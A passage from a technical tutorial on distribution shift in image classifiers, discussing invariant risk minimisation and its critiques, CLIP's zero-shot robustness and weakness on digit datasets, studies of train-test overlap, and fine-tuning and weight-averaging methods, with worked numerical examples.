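| Test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 |

IRM was ten points better when its settings were chosen using test labels, but almost no better otherwise. This is because, when the test environment is the one with reversed colours, the colour rule scores better on held-out training images, so validating on them rejects the settings that make IRM work. Artificial shifts that changed the digits' colours might help here, but they would not help with a spurious feature that no augmentation alters.

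DomainBed does not rule out that some methods help. A method can improve accuracy on one of the seven datasets without improving the average. Ordinary training in DomainBed also already includes augmentation and, on the photographic datasets, a pretrained network, so comparisons against it do not measure the benefit of either.

### The case against invariant risk minimisation

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski questioned the principle itself in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They studied a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the means of the spurious features vary. They proved that a linear classifier may need more training environments than there are spurious dimensions, because with fewer, a combination of spurious features can look invariant.

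IRM can favour a combination of spurious features even when each feature varies between the training environments. For example, let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let two spurious features be independent given y, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 2y and y in the first environment, and y and 2y in the second. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but their sum s has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. The best last layer for s is therefore the same in both environments, with log-odds of 3s, and classifies 98% of the images correctly. Training with IRM would favour s over a genuine feature with 75% accuracy. If the means change sign in the target, the accuracy of the classifier based on s drops to 2%.

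The sum would fail in a third environment with the means 2y and −y, because its mean there is only y and the best log-odds are s. No other combination of the two features passes in all three environments. But photographs may have hundreds of spurious dimensions, and few datasets have that many environments.

For non-linear networks the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed classifiers that nearly satisfy the IRM objective in training but behave like ordinarily trained classifiers on test images unlike the training images. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found in 2021 that IRMv1 can miss the invariant rule even in simple problems close to Colored MNIST, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

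Supporters of the approach replied mainly by narrowing the claim. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary training with IRM as the amount of data grows. Under covariate shift, the two methods reach the same solution given enough data, and neither is clearly better with limited data. When a hidden common cause or an effect of the label creates the spurious feature, ordinary training stays biased however many images it uses, while IRM can come close to the right rule. This fits DomainBed's finding if most of its datasets are closer to covariate shift than to Colored MNIST.

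In 2021, Ahuja and other colleagues accepted that invariance alone is not enough for some classification problems, and added a limit on how much information the features may carry. In the same year, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a different algorithm can work with fewer environments. In a variant of the same model, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. These guarantees apply to simplified data and don't establish whether a network can find such features in photographs.

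Later re-evaluations criticised the experiments on both sides. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that earlier studies had overlooked the effect of batch size and that smaller batches improved IRM methods. It also found that using a single test environment can make a classifier look invariant when it isn't. On Colored MNIST, for example, a rule that follows the reversed colour would score 90% on the usual test environment but fail on both training environments.

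Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examined the datasets behind DomainBed's result. They argue that most popular benchmarks can't show the benefit of removing a spurious feature, because accuracy under shift rises with source accuracy on those benchmarks. If they are right, ordinary training would score best whether or not the special methods work. This weakens DomainBed as evidence against invariance, but it is not evidence for invariance. A developer still needs a reason to expect the next shift to look more like Colored MNIST than like a new set of photographs.

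## Pretraining on large and varied image collections

Most of the digit networks so far started from random weights and were trained only on MNIST. Pretraining means first training a network on a larger and more varied collection of images, which may include the backgrounds, fonts and lighting that MNIST lacks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the best-known network pretrained in this way. CLIP learned from 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied each one.

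### Matching images with captions

CLIP has an image encoder, which is a feature extractor, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions as the image vector. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1. The similarity of an image and a text is the dot product of their vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

Each training batch contains 32,768 images with their captions. The program computes the similarity between every image and every caption, about a billion pairs, and multiplies each similarity by a learned number of at most 100. Softmax turns each image's scaled similarities into probabilities for all the captions in the batch, and the cross-entropy loss is low if the true caption has a high probability. The program does the same for each caption over all the images and averages the two losses.

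If a batch has only two pairs, and an image has a score of 4 with its own caption and 2 with the other, the true caption has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false ones, which is why the loss is called contrastive.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. They found this inefficient, because the same image can have many descriptions. Matching whole captions to images doesn't require the network to predict the wording.

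### Zero-shot classification

CLIP can classify images from a dataset it wasn't trained on. The developer writes a short text, called a prompt, for each class, and CLIP predicts the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. In a made-up example with vectors of only two numbers, an image of a 3 has the vector (0.28, 0.96), and the multiplier is 10.

| Prompt | Text vector | Similarity | Score | Probability (%) |
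|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of the number "1" | (1, 0) | 0.280 | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| A photo of the number "3" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.936 | 9.36 | 79.5 |
| A photo of the number "8" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.800 | 8.00 | 20.4 |

The similarity for "3" is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936. With a multiplier of 100, the order of the classes would be the same but the probability of a 3 would exceed 99.99%. The text vectors act as the weights of a final layer, so the program needs to compute them only once per dataset.

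The wording of the prompts affects accuracy. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. Radford and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points by adding "A photo of a" before the class name, and by another 3.5 points by averaging the text vectors from 80 different prompts. For datasets of written text, putting the word or number in quotation marks helped.

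Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images from the target dataset, but CLIP's reported zero-shot scores do not come from a strictly blind test. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that, while developing CLIP, they repeatedly checked its accuracy on full validation sets, which often had thousands of labelled images.

### CLIP on the ImageNet test sets

The best CLIP network classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on it. Their accuracy differed on the shifted test sets. The ResNet-50 that Bartkowiak and colleagues trained on ImageNet scored 24.4% on sketches, while zero-shot CLIP scored 60.2%.

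The table gives more of Radford and colleagues' results, in per cent. The last column is for a leading network of the time that was trained for ImageNet.

| Test images | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, last layer trained on ImageNet | Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
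| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |

Zero-shot CLIP has high effective robustness, meaning that its accuracy under shift is higher than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. For CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, the linear fit from Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNet-V2, and CLIP scored 5.7 points more. Across seven shifted test sets, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

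Much of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues trained a new last layer on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. On ImageNet-V2, the line now predicts 74.6%, so the effective robustness is only 1.3 points. The feature extractor was the same in both cases, so the loss must come from how the new last layer uses the features. It may have learned relations that hold only in ImageNet, but Radford and colleagues say they have no confident explanation.

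Part of the difference on ObjectNet comes from the class names. The zero-shot classifier used ObjectNet's own names, which raised its accuracy by 2.3 points compared with using ImageNet's. A last layer trained on ImageNet can't be adjusted this way.

### CLIP on digits

CLIP did much worse on handwritten digits. Its zero-shot accuracy on MNIST was 88.4%, below the 92.5% that Radford and colleagues got from a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. They searched CLIP's 400 million training images for anything similar to MNIST and found almost nothing. CLIP did better on digitally rendered text, which was common in its training data.

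"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, concludes that the model does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalisation. CLIP instead relies on its training collection being large enough to make every later image in-distribution, which the paper calls "a naive assumption that, as MNIST demonstrates, is easy to violate".

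CLIP scored 51.0% on SVHN, but the task was to transcribe full house numbers rather than classify cropped digits. A network trained for that task scored 96.4%. Because the tasks differ, CLIP's score is not comparable with the 25.4% of French and colleagues' MNIST network. After looking at the errors, Radford and colleagues suspect that CLIP has difficulty with repeated characters and with small, blurry images.

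CLIP's features contained enough information to classify MNIST digits, despite its weak score. When Radford and colleagues trained a last layer on the labelled MNIST digits, accuracy rose to 99.2%. The best of the 56 other networks in their comparison reached 98.9% with the same procedure, so features good enough for MNIST are common. CLIP's difficulty was in matching such unfamiliar images with the right text. Radford and colleagues report no last-layer score for SVHN.

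### Digit scores in 2025 and 2026

Later tests of image-text networks use the ten-class version of SVHN. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), for example, lists 26,032 test images for SVHN, the number of cropped test digits. The table below gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent from three other papers.

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, tested a large CLIP network, ViT-L/14. A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them together instead of sliding filters over the image. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a classification loss to CLIP's training and compares the result with ordinary CLIP. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) further trains a smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/32, on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. It uses CLIP's loss, the paper's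 own loss, and SigLIP's loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary CLIP network in *SuperCLIP* | 44.1 | 39.2 |
| With the added classification loss | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 69.6 | 38.2 |
| Further trained with CLIP's loss | 59.2 | 29.1 |
| Further trained with SigLIP's loss | 59.9 | 22.2 |
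| Further trained with the paper's own loss | 63.1 | 30.4 |

All these networks exceed the 20% accuracy that always answering "1" would give on SVHN, one of them by only about two points. They remain far below the accuracy of about 87% reached by networks trained on half a million synthetic printed digits, so for this task a smaller set of suitable images was more useful than hundreds of millions of miscellaneous ones.

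Improvements on photographs did not carry over to digits. Further training with CLIP's loss raised accuracy on ImageNet from 64.4% to 65.3% and on sketches from 44.2% to 47.2%, but lowered the MNIST score by ten points and the SVHN score by nine. SuperCLIP's added loss raised accuracy on sketches and ObjectNet by about four points each but slightly lowered the digit scores. A newer network's higher ImageNet score therefore does not show that it classifies digits better.

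Zero-shot digit scores also depend on how the test is done. Radford and colleagues report 87.2% on MNIST for the same ViT-L/14 network that scores 76.4% in the table. Different prompts are a likely reason for the gap. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little.

The newest image-text networks are more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracy of 83% to 85% for them and 77.0% for CLIP, but these figures do not cover digits.

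Self-supervised encoders learn from images without labels or captions, so they cannot match an image with a prompt. Using one as a classifier requires training at least a last layer on labelled images. Radford and colleagues did this on MNIST with several versions of an older encoder, SimCLRv2, and got accuracies between 97% and 99%. For a more recent encoder, *DINOv3* (2025) reports accuracies obtained this way on twelve small datasets, with an average of 93.0%, but these do not include MNIST or SVHN. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes reading text as a weakness of DINOv3, so its accuracy on other photographs may not predict its accuracy on the house numbers in SVHN.

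The general multimodal models of autumn 2026, which take text and images and answer in text, also seem to have no published scores on MNIST or SVHN. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests some of them on 24 visual tasks, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the images that the paper calls in-distribution and 80.6% on the out-of-distribution ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%.

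These models were not trained on the tasks, so the drop may only mean that the second set of images is harder. The drop does not measure a shift from the models' own training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect. The scores also do not measure how well the models would read a blurry house number.

A digit test of such a model would also need a rule for scoring its answers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that models sometimes gave an answer outside the supplied list of classes or said they didn't know. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also varied slightly between repeated runs, even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable.

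### Transferable features or familiar test images

Researchers disagree about why pretraining on web images helps under distribution shift. Some think varied images force a network to learn features that also work on new kinds of image. Others think web collections already contain sketches, cartoons and toys, so test sets such as ImageNet-R are no longer out-of-distribution.

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of test images from 35 datasets. They found none for 9 of the datasets, including MNIST. The median overlap was 2.2% of the test images, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird photographs. Near-copies therefore explain almost none of CLIP's accuracy on these datasets, although the researchers could not check how many their detector had missed.

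Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the effect of CLIP's training images from that of its training method. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in using more images, captions instead of labels, and a contrastive loss. To vary one of these at a time, they used ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original text from the web. This let them train networks with captions and CLIP's loss on ImageNet's images, and compare them with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs.

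Switching from ImageNet's images to YFCC's changed robustness substantially. The number of images, the captions and the contrastive loss had little or no effect. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a large training set.

Their result shows that the choice of images matters, but both views predict this. A more varied collection may teach better features, or it may contain more images like those in the test sets.

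A smaller comparison by Radford and colleagues suggests that the content of the training images affects accuracy on individual tasks. They trained one network on a filtered part of YFCC and another on an equally large part of CLIP's own collection. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But on bird species the YFCC network scored 19.9% and the other 4.5%, and on flowers they scored 48.6% and 21.7%. Birds and flowers are common subjects for photographers, so YFCC probably contains more of them.

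In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed web images from CLIP's training data if they were more similar to a test image than any ImageNet image was, then trained CLIP again. For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a cat had a similarity of 0.6 with it, they would remove every web image whose similarity with the sketch was above 0.6.

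The new networks lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks with the same ordinary accuracy. High similarity to the test images therefore cannot fully explain the robustness. But the removal leaves many sketches in the collection, since a sketch of a different cat in a different pose may have a similarity of only 0.5.

The same group then removed whole styles from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) divides web images into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The researchers trained networks on each kind alone and on mixtures of both, with up to 16 million renditions. When tested on renditions, a network trained with a few renditions did better than one trained with many more photographs instead, so the extra photographs did not make up for the missing style.

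The photographs still helped. Networks trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests. This suggests that networks learn some features from photographs that also apply to drawings, and that they need only a modest number of drawings to make use of those features.

The results of the two experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues are compatible if CLIP needs examples of a style but not close matches to the test images. CLIP's poor result on MNIST is consistent with this, because its training data contained almost no images in a style that resembled MNIST's. The evidence is strongest for drawings and photographs of objects. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment by removing all house numbers, or all printed digits, from a web collection and then testing on SVHN.

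### Why further training can damage the features

A developer usually wants to train a pretrained network further on labelled images of the task. Full fine-tuning changes all the network's weights, while linear probing keeps the feature extractor fixed and trains only a new last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares the two in a simplified linear network. It proves that when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, full fine-tuning distorts the features, and linear probing does better on the target but worse on the source.

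A network with three weights is enough to show the distortion. Let s and t be the strengths of the light and dark strokes, respectively, that form a 1. The network computes the score v(as + bt), where a and b are the weights of the feature extractor and v is the weight of the last layer. It classifies the image as a 1 if the score is above 0.5. Pretraining has set a and b to 0.5, so the feature as + bt gives equal weight to light and dark strokes. The new last layer starts at v = 0.1.

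The source contains only light digits (s = 1, t = 0), and training adjusts the weights until the score for these digits is 1. The target contains dark digits (s = 0, t = 1).

| Training | a | b | v | Source score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Last layer only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All weights, in small steps | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

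Full fine-tuning raises a together with v, but b doesn't change because t is 0 in every source image. The extractor now responds twice as strongly to light digits as to dark ones, so v grows less and the dark 1 ends up below the threshold. The source images can't be used to detect the problem, because both kinds of training reach a score of exactly 1 on them.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the last layer reaches v = 2 while a and b are still equal. The loss on the source is then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the dark digit stays correctly classified. In a real network some loss remains, and fine-tuning can still improve the features for the source. Because it starts from a sensible last layer, it tends to distort them less.

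The theory covers cases where the pretrained features are good for the target. If the features carry too little information about house numbers, keeping them fixed does not correct this. Linear probing can also reduce robustness, as it did when Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's last layer on ImageNet.

### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, keep both versions of the network and combine them. They fine-tune the zero-shot network in the usual way, then average every weight with its old value:

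θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

Here θ₀ is the old weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than the original.

If fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' class scores. Suppose the networks give these scores for cat and dog:

| Network | Photograph of a cat | Sketch of a cat |
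|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | cat 2, dog 3 | cat 4, dog 1 |
| Fine-tuned on photographs | cat 6, dog 1 | cat 2, dog 3 |
| Average, with α = 0.5 | cat 4, dog 2 | cat 3, dog 2 |

Each network is wrong about one image, but their average is right about both because each network has a larger margin where it is right than where it is wrong. If the fine-tuned network gave the sketch scores of 2 for cat and 9 for dog, the average would also be wrong.

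Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the old and new weights, even when all layers have changed and averaging the weights no longer averages the scores. They connect this with earlier results for networks that share part of their training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) says the method improves accuracy under shift without lowering accuracy on the source.

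A network without a text encoder has no zero-shot classifier to use as θ₀. For such networks, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains only a last layer, then averages the resulting network's weights with those of the fully fine-tuned network, usually with α set to 0.5.

Ilharco and colleagues used weight averaging to improve CLIP on tasks where it is weak. They fine-tuned the image encoder but not the last layer, which the text encoder supplies. On each of nine tasks, including MNIST and SVHN, the averaged network was 15 to 60 percentage points more accurate than the original, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. Averaging worked better for larger networks.

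They also ran the digit transfer in both directions. Fine-tuning the large CLIP network on MNIST and then averaging raised its accuracy on SVHN from 58.6% to 68.9%. The same procedure on SVHN raised its accuracy on MNIST from 76.4% to 93.2%. They chose α using held-out images from the fine-tuning dataset and ImageNet, so no labels from the other digit collection influenced the choice.

The 68.9% is much better than the 25% to 37% of networks trained only on MNIST, but slightly below the 70.9% that Heidari and Guo reached with a small LeNet and augmented MNIST digits, and far below the best adaptation results. Pretraining and augmentation might work well together, since they supply different kinds of variation, but this experiment did not combine them.

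Fine-tuning on MNIST may have taught CLIP something more general than the shapes of handwritten digits. In another test, Ilharco and colleagues split the ten SVHN digits into two groups and used only one group for fine-tuning and averaging. Accuracy on the other group rose from 72.8% to 88.9%. The network cannot have learned those digits' labels from the fine-tuning images, so it probably became better at matching a cropped digit with a text about a number. Both scores are higher than those for all ten digits because the network chose between only about five classes.

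Pretraining can also add a spurious feature. CLIP learned to recognise written words during pretraining, so a note with the word "dog" on it can make it classify a cat as a dog. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with wrong class names printed on them, then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Accuracy rose by 41 percentage points on 110 real photographs with misleading notes, even though their classes were not in the fine-tuning data. The developers knew which feature was misleading and could generate images in which it no longer predicted the label.

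### A few labelled target images

A developer can train a new last layer for a pretrained encoder on a few labelled target images. Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested 50 encoders in *MIEB*, both with prompts and with a last layer trained on 16 labelled images per class. The table gives average scores in per cent over 23 tasks for prompts and 22 for the trained layer. Most tasks are in both sets.

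| Encoder | Prompts only | 16 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 62.1 | 80.1 |
| SigLIP, so400m version | 70.8 | 84.6 |
| EVA02-CLIP, bigE-14-plus version | 70.8 | 86.0 |
| E5-V, built from a multimodal language model | 50.0 | 74.5 |

The labels add between 14 and 25 points. At 16 per class, SVHN would need only 160 labelled images. These averages do not show how much accuracy on SVHN would improve, but on MNIST, training a new last layer on all the training labels raised CLIP's accuracy from 88.4% to 99.2%, so a new last layer can make a large difference on digits.

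Training on only a few labelled images per class may be no better than prompting CLIP. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was on average as accurate as a last layer trained on the same features with four labelled images per class. A single photograph of a dog on a sofa doesn't show which of the two the label refers to, whereas a prompt states the class directly. The number of labelled images needed to match the prompts varied by dataset, from less than one per class to an estimated 184, with a median of 5.4.

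Radford and colleagues tried to combine prompts and labels by starting from the zero-shot weights and penalising a last layer for moving away from them. Tuning often selected a penalty so strong that the labels had almost no effect. Another way to combine the two is to average the weights after fine-tuning, which *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* also tests with few labels.

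Labels for training the last layer should come from the target distribution. When Radford and colleagues trained last layers on ImageNet, 16 labels per class gave the same ImageNet accuracy as text prompts but lower accuracy under shift. More labels raised ImageNet accuracy further but removed most of the remaining effective robustness.

Several adaptation experiments used 1,000 labelled house numbers for tuning, or about 100 per class. That is more than six times the number per class in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. A developer with these images could train a last layer on 800 and measure its accuracy on the other 200.
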